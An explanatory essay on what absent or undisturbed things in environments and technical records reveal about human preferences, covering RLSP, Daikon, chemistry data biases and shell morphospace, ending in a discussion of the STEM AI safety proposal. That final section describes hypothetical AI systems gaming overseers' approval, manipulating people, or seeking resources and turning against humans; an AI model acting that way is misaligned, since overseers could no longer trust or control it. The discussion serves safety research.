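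In a comparison on a grid of 25 tiles, the new method's mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If the learner labels every tile either "allowed" or "forbidden", this error is the share of tiles it labels wrongly. But very little of the improvement seems to come from separating the two types of walker. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, and the average error was 0.0267 when the learner treated all the walkers as one type and 0.0233 when it allowed for two. Comparing people with different tastes is a sound idea, but this experiment is weak evidence that it helps much in practice.

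The learner also forbade some ordinary tiles that neither type of walker had visited. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for adding a rule is too low, the learner will treat tiles that people merely dislike as forbidden. Someone also has to specify how many types of people there are, and the learner can't represent a rule that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

Comparing people only helps if their tastes differ. Suppose every commuter dislikes heights so much that crossing the bridge feels like an extra 25 minutes. With the same invented figures as before, each would choose the bridge on only about 0.6% of trips. The probability of avoiding it on all ten trips is about 94%, compared with 100% if it is forbidden, so ten trips hardly help to distinguish the dislike from a rule. Even a thousand commuters with the same fear would include nobody who crosses the bridge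 happily.

The learner could still observe what commuters do when avoiding the bridge takes much longer. Suppose roadworks lengthen the ring road and town centre routes to 70 minutes each, and the coast road is closed. Even with the extra 25 minutes for dislike, the bridge counts as a 35-minute journey, so commuters who merely dislike it should nearly always cross. The probability that one of them would still take another route is about 1 in 1,100. A single commuter who takes a 70-minute route is therefore better evidence of a rule than ten ordinary trips, provided the learner has judged the strength of the dislike correctly.

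## What does an undisturbed environment reveal about the people who live in it?

A learner that watches commuters can count the trips on which they avoided the bridge. Often there is no record of what people did, and the learner sees only the result. For example, an unbroken vase on the floor of a busy hallway suggests that people care about it, because otherwise somebody would probably have knocked it over by now.

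In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. People easily forget to mention such wishes because their homes already satisfy them. The robot has never seen Alice cross the room, so it has to infer what she wants from the room as she left it.

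### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), describes Alice's preferences as a set of weights, such as a penalty for each broken vase. For any set of weights, it considers every past that could have led to the present state and adds up their probabilities:

P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(past | preferences)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in the present state. The probability of each sequence depends on how likely Alice was to choose each action and how likely each action was to have the effect it had. As in the commuter example, the algorithm assumes that people usually make good choices but not always the best ones. It then adjusts the weights, step by step, to make the present state as probable as possible.

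In this example with invented figures, Alice can cross the room by a short route, which has a 50% chance of knocking over the vase, or by a longer one that never does. She takes the short route on 75% of crossings if she doesn't care about the vase and on 5% if she does. The table shows how much each possible past contributes to the probability that the vase is intact after two crossings.

| Past that leaves the vase intact | If Alice doesn't care | If Alice cares |
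|---|---|---|
| Short route both times | 14% | less than 1% |
| Each route once, in either order | 19% | 5% |
| Long route both times | 6% | 90% |
| Total | 39% | 95% |

The intact vase is about 2.4 times as likely if Alice cares. A robot that starts with even odds should therefore be 71% confident that she does. After ten crossings, the odds would be about 85 to 1.

The robot can't learn Alice's preferences this way if they don't affect how her room looks. Lindner and Shah (2021) give the example of carpets in their blog post about this research, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*. The room looks the same whether Alice likes walking on them or hates it.

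*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet that shows footprints. If the carpet has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose, and the robot should avoid it too. This inference is especially strong if the carpet lies on the shortest path.

### Tests in small simulated rooms

A robot that followed only the inferred preferences would tend to leave everything as it was. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. It arises because the method assumes that Alice has already arranged the room to suit herself. In the 2019 tests, the robot therefore maximised a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and its explicit instructions.

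Shah and colleagues compared the RLSP robot with three others. The first followed its instructions and ignored everything else. The second was also penalized for changing any feature of the room. The third was penalized for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, so it avoided irreversible damage. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted.

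| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train running, as instructed | Yes | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Yes |
| Keep the train running without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
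| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot penalized for change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since Alice's preferences about it would not help explain the present state.

In the apple test, the basket was empty at the start and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and continued picking them. In the battery tests, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries around. Either preference would explain why she had used one up, and RLSP couldn't tell them apart from a single state.

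RLSP failed the last test because Alice's shortest route didn't pass near the vase. She had no opportunity to break it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it.

The robot avoided this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered pasts in which she began at the purple door, from which the shortest route led through the vase. Shah and colleagues point out that uncertainty improved the result. But the robot was right partly by luck, because Alice had started elsewhere. An Alice who didn't care about vases would have left the same room, and the robot would have drawn the same conclusion about her.

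### What the robot has to know already

RLSP needs an accurate model of how the world works, and these tests supplied one. Without it, a robot can't separate what Alice did from what happened by itself. If it didn't know that dust settles, for example, it might conclude that she wanted her vase dusty.

The researchers also chose by hand which features of the room could matter, such as the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, the paper behind the blog post, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain why some restriction is necessary. A learner that could invent any preference might infer that Alice valued only this exact arrangement of the room. That preference would explain the present state perfectly but give the robot no guidance about any other state.

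The robot must also assume how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it remains unsure what she wants, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, the effect depends on the type of preference. A robot that assumes Alice had 100 steps to pick apples, and finds only two in the basket, infers that she didn't want them much. If it assumes that a vase has survived for 100 steps, it treats this as stronger evidence that she wants the vase intact.

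Shah and colleagues found that RLSP still tended to infer correctly what not to do when the assumed time was too long. But Alice did care about the vase in these tests, so the mistake only made the robot surer of something true. In the example with two routes, a robot that assumes ten crossings when there were two will be 99% confident that Alice cares, instead of 71%. It will be just as confident if she is careless and the vase survived by chance.

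How far back the evidence goes also depends on how long traces last. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) uses heat and ultraviolet cameras to detect the marks people leave when they touch things, which fade within seconds or minutes. A chair with no trace of warmth shows that nobody has sat in it recently, but not whether anyone sat in it last week. A carpet without footprints is evidence only about the time since someone last vacuumed it, while a broken vase normally stays broken until somebody replaces it.

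### A state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues suggest a more direct way to interpret the present state. They treat it as if people had chosen it from all the states they could have produced. The probability of the choice depends on the average reward of the pasts that lead to each state:

P(state | preferences) = e^(β × average reward of pasts ending in that state) ÷ *Z*

Here β has the same meaning as in the commuter example, and *Z* is the sum of the same expression over all possible states. This formula resembles the 2019 one but can give different results. Suppose only two pasts end with an intact vase, and their values of e^(β × reward) are 9 and 1. Before each formula divides by its own total, the 2019 one adds these values to get 10, while the newer one averages the rewards first, which gives √(9 × 1), or 3. A low-reward past that Alice would hardly ever have chosen adds little to the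 2019 sum but can greatly lower the newer formula's average.

The main advantage of the newer version is that it treats the state of the environment as a choice, just as Jeon and colleagues treat other evidence about what people want, such as demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. A robot can then combine the evidence by multiplying the probabilities of these choices. In a small example with a rug, the state of the room was as informative as telling the robot to avoid the rug or physically correcting its path.

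The robot still has to work out what people could have chosen, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get this wrong. If it doesn't know that the door nearest the carpet has been locked for years, it will wrongly conclude that people deliberately avoided stepping on the carpet.

### Later work

RLSP adds up every possible past, which is practical only in very small worlds. Lindner and colleagues extended it to simulated robots as Deep RLSP. This version learns to predict which action led to a given state and what the state was before that action, so it can step backwards from the present. It then simulates forwards from the reconstructed starting point, using its current estimate of the person's preferences. If the estimate wrongly implies that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulation will break it, but the backward one contains an intact vase. The program reduces the difference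 by lowering its estimate of how much she values a broken vase.

The researchers tested this mainly on robot movement. They gave the program a single state from a skilled simulated runner, including the speeds of its joints, and had it learn the same behaviour. The program scored 4,591 at running forwards, compared with 13,236 for a robot trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which only rewarded similarity to the observed state, scored 6,466. But only the full method learned to balance on one leg in a way that resembled the original.

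These results show that one state can reveal much about what somebody is doing, but they are weak evidence about what people avoid. To study avoidance, Lindner and colleagues returned to the rooms from 2019, where Deep RLSP, using the same hand-chosen features, worked wherever the original had. They also found it hard to train the models that step backwards in time. When the program learned skills such as balancing, it simulated at most ten steps of the past to stop errors from building up, and it would need a much longer history to learn from an intact vase in a hallway that people avoid breaking it.

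*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) proposes that people work out what an unseen person was thinking by reconstructing what that person did. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of calculation much faster by tracing paths backwards from the observed state, as graphics programs trace light back from a camera. The method needed about 10 simulated paths for each possible goal, compared with over 300,000 for an earlier method. Its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people.

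Chandra and colleagues describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the assumed length of the past. Their own method considers pasts of every length and allows for the person being partway through a task. Otherwise, a robot that arrives in a home when someone has painted half a wall might conclude that they like it half painted. However, the experiments were about people's goals, such as which gem someone was walking towards or which word they were spelling with blocks, and not about what they took care to avoid.

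Few researchers have since tried to infer what people avoid from a single undisturbed state. Research on tidying robots is closely related, but it focuses on where people want things to go. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot uses the positions of existing objects to decide where new ones belong, placing a jar of peanut butter next to the bread, for example. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that such methods can perform poorly when a room contains few objects.

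*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still tries to avoid damage by comparing the effects of each action with those of doing nothing, without considering how the room came to be as it is. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, come closer to Alice's problem. They gave 16 language models requests with unstated limits that a model could discover by exploring a simulated environment, though the clues didn't have to be things that people had left undisturbed. The best model passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios.

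### What would have happened if nobody cared?

An intact object is good evidence of care only if leaving it intact took people extra effort. In the example with two routes, Alice had to walk further to spare the vase. If the route past the vase were the longer one, an Alice who didn't care might take it on only 25% of crossings. The vase would then have about a 26% chance of surviving ten crossings, so its survival would favour care by less than 4 to 1, compared with 85 to 1 when the route past the vase was shorter.

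People can also want something they have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People need it in the air, but human effort didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The opposite problem arises when people want a change but can't spare the time or effort to make it. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

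Most homes also have more than one resident, but both versions of RLSP assume a single person. In a shared flat, the vase may be intact because one resident loves it and the others are afraid of an argument. The robot should still avoid the vase, but it should not conclude that all the residents like it.

The hardest quantity to estimate is how likely the vase was to survive if nobody cared. In the original example, this was 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%, after ten crossings. If careless people would have broken the vase on only 1% of crossings, it would have had a 90% chance of surviving all ten, and finding it intact would be almost no evidence of care. We can't tell which figure is right from the vase's present state.

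Other objects in the hallway might help. If cardboard boxes next to the vase are dented on every side, people evidently bump into things there, and the intact vase is more likely a sign of care. If the boxes are in perfect condition too, perhaps people rarely walk that way. The comparison assumes that people would treat the boxes and an unwanted vase alike, so the robot would still need some prior knowledge of boxes, vases and people.

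## What do the gaps in engineering and scientific records stand for?

Technical records show the results of people's choices but rarely what they decided against, or why. Engineers keep plans of the bridges they built, and chemists publish the reactions that worked. At least six causes can keep a design or an experiment out of a technical corpus, which is a body of records such as designs, program code, measurements and papers.

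| Why it is missing | Example | What could reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| It is physically impossible | A machine that runs for ever without fuel | The laws of physics; the gap is the same in every country and period |
| It costs too much | Aluminium saucepans in 1850 | Prices; the design appears once the material is cheap |
| It is forbidden | New asbestos roofing where the law bans it | Laws and their dates; the design appears before the ban and in countries without one |
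| People dislike it, or it harms them | A desk lamp as bright as a lighthouse | Complaints and injuries; similar designs appear where nobody sits nearby |
| Nobody has thought of it | Suitcases with wheels in 1900 | A trial, which succeeds without any new technology |
| Somebody tried it but never reported it | A failed chemical reaction | Laboratory notebooks and orders for materials |

More records of the same kind won't separate these causes, because any of the six would produce the same gap. A learner needs a case where the causes would produce different records. Aluminium was very expensive in 1850. A century later it was cheap and many kitchens had aluminium pans, so price had probably kept them out before. If the pans had still been missing, the learner would have had to look for another cause.

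### Rules in running programs

Program code is a convenient place to study such gaps because a computer can run a program thousands of times and record what it does. A tool called Daikon uses these recordings to guess a program's unwritten rules. It starts with a long list of possible rules and discards each one that any run breaks. The list includes rules such as "x is always the same", "x is never zero" and "x stays between two limits" (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*).

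Some rules survive only by coincidence. Ernst (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, explains how Daikon filters them out. Suppose the recorded values of x fall in a range of *r* whole numbers that includes zero, but x is never zero in *s* samples. If every number in the range were equally likely, the probability of this would be:

(1 − 1/*r*)ˢ

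This is the omission formula again, with 1/*r* in place of *t*. Daikon reports the rule only if the probability is below a chosen threshold. With a range of 100 numbers and a threshold of 1%, it needs 459 samples.

Ernst used the 1% threshold for demonstration and recommends a much smaller one in practice. If Daikon checked a million false rules, a 1% threshold could let through up to 10,000 of them by chance. A threshold of one in a million would require 1,375 samples in the same example, only about three times as many as the 1% threshold.

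A stricter threshold doesn't help if the numbers aren't equally likely. Suppose x is zero once in every 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no zero in 459 samples is then more than 95%, so Daikon will probably report a false rule that x is never zero.

Ernst describes a test in which two programmers had to add a feature to a 563-line program with no comments or other documentation. The tool Daikon had analysed 100 of the program's 5,542 test cases and reported that one input to a function was always zero. The function could handle other values, but the rest of the program never supplied any, so the programmers could ignore them.

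Another reported rule was that two functions always ran equally often. The program called the first function to decide whether to call the second, so equal counts meant the answer had never been "no". This turned out to be true of the 100 test cases but not of the program in general.

The programmers also learned from a rule that Daikon did not report. They had expected one number always to be smaller than another. When they searched the recordings for exceptions, they found an error that no one had noticed when running the 5,542 test cases.

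More data can make a misleading rule look better supported. Ernst ran Daikon on a small program with 100 lists of random numbers, and Daikon reported that no number was below −100. With another 100 lists it also found an upper limit, and with larger collections it always found both. The limits came from how the researchers had generated the numbers, so more lists from the same source could only confirm them.

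Programmers can try to prove that a case missing from their records is impossible, which most people with a gap in their records can't do. In *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) passed Daikon's guesses to a second tool, which tries to prove from the program's text that a rule holds in every possible run. If the proof succeeds, the missing case is impossible and not just untested.

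### Rules that programmers almost always follow

Daikon drops a rule after a single exception, but someone looking for mistakes is interested in the exceptions. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for unwritten rules in the code of two operating systems, Linux and OpenBSD. They used a program that read the code without running it.

Operating systems use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, and code that takes a lock normally has to release it. If a call to take a lock is followed once by a call to release it, that could be a coincidence. If this happens 999 times out of 1,000, there is probably a rule, and the one exception is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues scored each possible rule by how far its record exceeds a success rate of 90%:

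*z* = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) ÷ √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply and *e* is the number where the code follows it. A rule that holds in three places out of four scores −1, one that holds in 99 out of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10.4. A person reads the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stops when too many are false alarms.

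The method works well on code partly because the opportunities are visible. Every place that takes a lock is an opportunity to release it, so *n* counts opportunities. Most other records don't include that count.

One of the checkers looked for functions whose result programmers almost always test for failure, then for places where somebody had forgotten the test. It found 195 errors in the two systems and raised 37 false alarms. Of the errors, 116 involved functions that the researchers had not known could fail.

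If most programmers share a pointless habit, the score will be just as high. Engler and colleagues could check many of their rules in other ways. They gave priority to functions with names like "lock" and "unlock", which programmers choose to explain what the functions do. They also sent almost all the errors to the systems' maintainers, who often changed the code.

### Habit in the chemistry laboratory

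Chemists can test whether a gap in their records comes from habit by running the missing experiments. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) did this in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* for a family of crystals grown in hot water from metal compounds and amines, which are organic molecules containing nitrogen. Different amines give different crystal structures, so chemists have reason to try many. A public database of crystal structures contained 415 amines, but 70 of them (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures.

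Jia and colleagues ruled out the other explanations one at a time. Chemists had used the technique for over 50 years, and none of the amines made it harder to carry out. To rule out cost and availability, they chose 55 amines that major suppliers sold at similar prices. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database.

The remaining possibility was that the popular amines formed crystals more readily. The researchers planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random from a range around published values. The students who ran and scored the 548 reactions carried out didn't know which amines were popular. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

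The popular amines had no detectable advantage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that people's choices explain the pattern. They don't claim to know which tendency was responsible. Chemists might copy what worked before, or they might find symmetrical molecules more appealing or easier to remember.

The argument is strong for these amines, but all the random reactions used the same vanadium and boron compounds, while the popularity figures covered many metals. The researchers also chose only amines that were easy to buy, so the experiment can't rule out cost as a reason chemists avoid others.

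The same laboratory's notebooks had a similar gap. They recorded 557 reactions that three students ran over three years, almost all at a pH of 8, as in an earlier published recipe. In the random experiments, reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, though more often at the higher end.

Jia and colleagues then trained two models to predict which reactions would succeed, one on 467 reactions that people had chosen and the other on 370 random ones. Both sets used the same 37 amines. On 110 new reactions, the model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time and the other 79%. Their predictions differed for 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. It seems to have treated conditions that people hadn't explored as conditions that don't work.

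The new reactions were also random, which gave the second model an advantage. But the researchers also compared the models' predictions on thousands of other possible reactions. For six new amines, the second model predicted successes that the first did not. The researchers tried ten of these reactions for each amine, and at least one worked for every amine.

Researchers can also have good reasons for favouring a reagent. Jia and colleagues give the example of polyethylene glycol, an additive for growing protein crystals that appears in 36% of the entries in a large protein database. Its true success rate is 59%, and some proteins won't crystallise with anything else, so if anything researchers should have used it more.

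### Failures that nobody publishes

Chemists also leave failed experiments out of their records. Chemistry World, reporting on the work of Jia and colleagues, calls these "dark reactions". Omitting them distorts a model in the opposite direction from omitting unexplored conditions. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* reports that models trained on old laboratory records became overconfident when the failures were left out.

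Another example is a reaction's yield, the share of the possible product that it gives. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* found that the recorded yields for one widely used reaction skew high. Low yields may be missing because chemists kept improving the reaction before publishing it, so the gap doesn't mean that the reaction usually goes well at the first attempt.

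### What chemists choose and what works

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, asked whether models trained on published reactions learn good chemistry or only what chemists tend to do. They collected 16,748 examples of the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses palladium to join two molecular fragments. A chemist must choose a solvent and a base for each pair of fragments, and several combinations may work. The researchers compared many models with a rule that always picks the most popular choice.

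| Task | Most popular choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of base the chemists used | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Name the type of solvent they used | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Name the solvent type within three guesses | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Pick which of two recipes gave the higher yield | 43.7% | 51.3% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than guessing the most popular choice. This seems too harsh for the solvents, where the best model's first guess was right far more often. But the first three tasks only test whether a model can predict what chemists chose. The last task used 316 pairs of reactions with the same fragments but different conditions and clearly different yields. The best model was barely better than a coin toss at picking the reaction with the higher yield. So the models learned something about chemists' preferences but very little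 about which conditions work better.

Beker and colleagues point out that if nobody has reported a solvent for some pair of fragments, it is only untested. They suspect that chemists often look up the most common recipe, use whatever is on the shelf, or keep to their laboratory's traditions. They propose having robots run the same reaction under many conditions, including ones that will probably do worse.

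Later work has moved in this direction. Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*, used the results of each round of experiments to guide the next. According to a headline in Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles*, an algorithm and a robot have found general conditions that double the yields of difficult couplings of this type. If better conditions existed, the older records had not reached the limits of what is chemically possible. Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set*, note that chemists increasingly publish the results of large systematic screens, which record what happened under every condition tested.

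Dates can also help explain a gap. *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions* (Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on laboratory notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca. The models' top three guesses included the correct set of added chemicals about 90% of the time, but the models need regular retraining because chemists' choices change over the years. The laws of chemistry don't change, so a gap that closes within a few years had another cause, such as fashion, price or a missing invention.

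### Shells that no animal grows

Biologists have been studying a similar problem since the 1960s, when the palaeontologist David Raup used a computer to draw every geometrically possible coiled shell. As *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* recounts, he described each shell with four numbers, such as how fast it widens and how much each turn overlaps the last. The set of all combinations is a theoretical morphospace, or space of possible shapes. McGhee (2010), in *The concept of the theoretical morphospace*, asks readers to picture a room whose floor is covered with orderly rows of glass shells. Most of these shells would match no known animal.

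Researchers have examined these gaps closely in ammonoids, extinct sea animals with spiral shells. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* (Tendler, Mayo and Alon, 2015) plots hundreds of groups of ammonoid species by *W*, how many times wider the spiral becomes with each turn, and *D*, the ratio of its inner radius to its outer one. The ammonoids fill a rough triangle on the plot, and the rest is nearly empty.

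Part of the triangle's edge lies near the curve *W* = 1/*D*, beyond which the turns of the shell no longer overlap. If *D* is 0.5, for example, this happens when *W* is greater than 2. Shells beyond the curve are possible, since some ammonoids and their probable ancestors had them, but they are weaker and move less easily through water. A learner with records of only the typical ammonoids would have had no way to tell that the curve is not a geometric limit.

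Mass extinctions were something like a repeated experiment. After each of three extinctions, the few surviving groups evolved into many new ones, which filled nearly the same triangle each time. The overlap between any two of the triangles was 71% to 84% of the total area they covered. This makes it unlikely that the rest of the space was empty because no group had evolved into it yet.

Tendler and colleagues think the triangle reflects a compromise between three needs: saving shell material, swimming fast and growing quickly. Each corner suits one need, and a shell outside the triangle would serve some of them worse and none better. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed the needs after seeing where the corners were. Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, explain natural shell shapes by the efficient use of material,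 once they allow for how shells thicken as they grow. The two accounts overlap but differ on how many needs are involved, and counting more shells of the usual shapes won't decide between them.

A shape can also be missing even though it looks advantageous. Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies and filter food from water, and some colonies grow as spirals. McKinney found that no real colony has the spiral shapes with the largest filtering surface. He built computer models of the missing colonies to see what else those shapes would involve. If the option that scores best on one measure never appears, the measure has probably left something out.

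*Widespread convergence towards functional optimization in the lower jaws of crocodile-line archosaurs* (2024) separates several reasons why jaw shapes can be rare or absent. The researchers generated hypothetical jaw outlines for crocodiles and their extinct relatives. Some outlines crossed over themselves, so no animal could have them. Others were possible but would have made the jaw slow, weak or hard to move through water, and very few real species had jaws like these. Others seemed to work but never evolved. Ancestry had a fairly weak influence on the real jaws.

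Biologists still disagree about how much of the empty space is due to natural selection, which removes shapes that work badly, and how much to the way embryos develop, which may never produce some shapes. *The logic of monsters* points out that nobody can measure a bias in development without knowing what shapes to expect if there were no bias. According to *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Raup dealt with this by basing his expectations on how shells grow. That is better than Daikon's assumption that all values are equally likely, but Raup's model predicts only which shells could exist, not how common each should be.

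### A limit on the height of steps

To see how a learner could narrow down the cause of a gap in building plans, suppose it has the plans of 10,000 staircases from one country, and none has a riser, the vertical part of a step, higher than 20 centimetres. Higher risers would save floor space because the staircase would need fewer steps. Suppose also that if only space and cost mattered, one staircase in ten would have risers above 20 centimetres. The chance that none of the first 100 would do so is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so those 100 plans are enough to establish the limit.

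The learner considers four explanations for why no stair riser is higher than 20 centimetres, and gives each a probability of 25%. The materials may be too weak for higher risers, a regulation may forbid them, builders may just be copying one another, or higher risers may not suit the bodies of the people who use the stairs. All four explanations predict that no riser will exceed 20 centimetres, so reading the other 9,900 plans leaves each at 25%.

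The learner then looks at different kinds of plan. Staircases of wood, stone and steel all have the same limit, and it is only slightly higher in countries without a regulation. Some channels that carry water downhill, which nobody climbs, have steps a metre high. The table gives the assumed probability of each observation under each explanation.

| Explanation | 10,000 similar staircases | Same limit in all materials | Similar limit without a regulation | Metre-high steps for water | Final probability |
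|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak materials | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Regulation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Builders' habit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Users' bodies | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 88% |

The learner gets the last column by multiplying the numbers in each row and dividing each product by the total for all four rows. Variation in material makes weak materials an unlikely explanation, variation between countries makes regulation unlikely, and variation in use makes the users' bodies a more likely explanation than habit. A few dozen well-chosen plans are therefore more useful than thousands of similar ones. But the learner must already know something about building to judge these probabilities, and it must realise that the tall steps are for water, not people.

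The explanations can also be linked. A government may limit the height of steps because people fall on high ones, in which case both the regulation and the users' bodies are causes. The distribution of heights could help show whether a regulation sets the exact limit. If it does, many builders who want to save space will choose risers of exactly 20 centimetres, and none will go higher. If people just find high steps unpleasant, the number of risers should fall gradually as height increases. Daikon similarly reports an upper limit when the values stop abruptly or pile up at the largest one.

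If building plans contain no steps higher than 20 centimetres because of users' bodies, people may be unable to climb higher steps, find them tiring, or fall on them more often. If the learner also has plans of ladders with rungs 30 centimetres apart, it can rule out inability, because people evidently can climb that high when they have something to hold. To distinguish tiredness from falls, it would need records of complaints or accidents, which building plans don't normally include.

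## Could a strong learner work out human limits and wishes from technical records alone?

If a learner can tell from building plans that high steps don't suit human bodies, it has learned something about people that nobody set out to teach it. This would be a problem for an AI safety proposal to build powerful AI systems that know very little about people and use them only for science and engineering. The proposal works only if these systems can't learn much about people from technical records.

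### Why keep an AI system ignorant of people?

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model how people think or what they approve of, partly because such systems are easier to check. Suppose engineers inspect a public transport plan that an AI system made for a city. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport, but if the system also knows what engineers approve of, the plan may be good mainly at winning their approval. They compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

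They also worry that a programming error could reverse a system's goal. This would do little harm in a system that solves puzzles, but if the goal described what people value, the system could pursue what they most want to avoid. A system that understands human psychology well is also close to being able to manipulate people.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train an AI system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its inner workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. It might still bring huge benefits, such as cures for major diseases. But it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires modeling people. Hubinger warns that its inventions could therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making safe AI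 more likely.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on the robot and the unbroken vase, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah's main objection was that people can make a system safer by judging how it reaches its answers, but this feedback also gives the system information about people. He guessed that the feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made the number up. A developer who wants to keep information about people out of the training data would have to give up much of this oversight.

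Shah thought that STEM AI might be the safer choice for systems only somewhat more intelligent than people, but he was more afraid of it at much higher levels. A system with goals of its own might want more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn against them. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on such a system forever. He saw it as a neglected option that might get people through a dangerous period.

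Today's leading language models learn about people from enormous amounts of human writing. The proposal is about a system that has read only technical records, and whether it would stay ignorant of people depends on what those records inadvertently reveal about them.

### Why these theorems?

In inverse constraint learning, researchers tell the learner what people could have done. A learner that understood physics well could work out much of this itself. It could calculate which bridges would stand and which engines would run, compare them with the ones in the records, and try to infer why nobody built the rest.

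Even mathematical training data can contain clues about people, because people choose what to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) points out that the rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statements are worth proving. That depends on the goals of whoever is doing the mathematics. If developers train a model on theorems that interested people, a sufficiently intelligent model could infer something about those people from the theorems included and left out.

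Some of those clues would be gaps. The rules of logic allow statements of any length, but a collection made for mathematicians contains very few that fill a hundred pages, perhaps because its makers have limited memory. The collection will also contain far more geometry in two and three dimensions than in 17, although the usual axioms don't single out any number of dimensions. Perhaps its makers live in a three-dimensional world. The learner would also have to consider mathematical explanations for both gaps. Short statements might be more useful in other proofs, and low dimensions have some special properties.

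This argument shows that the records contain the information, but a model might not use it. Training rewards the model for finding proofs, and the model might become far better at this than any person without inferring anything about who set the problems. It would be more likely to make such inferences if they helped it find proofs. A student who knows that an exercise comes from chapter six will try that chapter's methods first, and a model could gain a similar advantage from learning what its problem-setters tend to choose.

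Developers could reduce the leak by choosing theorems at random, so that the selection doesn't reflect human interests. But most random statements are useless, and practice on them might not help much with the theorems people care about. Developers could also let the system set its own problems. The agents in *Learning Formal Mathematics* start with only the axioms of a subject and make up their own conjectures, much as some systems learn Go by playing against themselves.

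Suppose the same data would have been just as likely if completely different beings had built the system. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then 1, and the data contain no evidence about the builders. Even data from Go contain a little evidence, because somebody chose the game and the size of the board. But the rules of Go fit on a page, while a library of engineering records contains millions of human choices. What a learner could infer from that library depends on what it is trying to find out.

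### That somebody made the records

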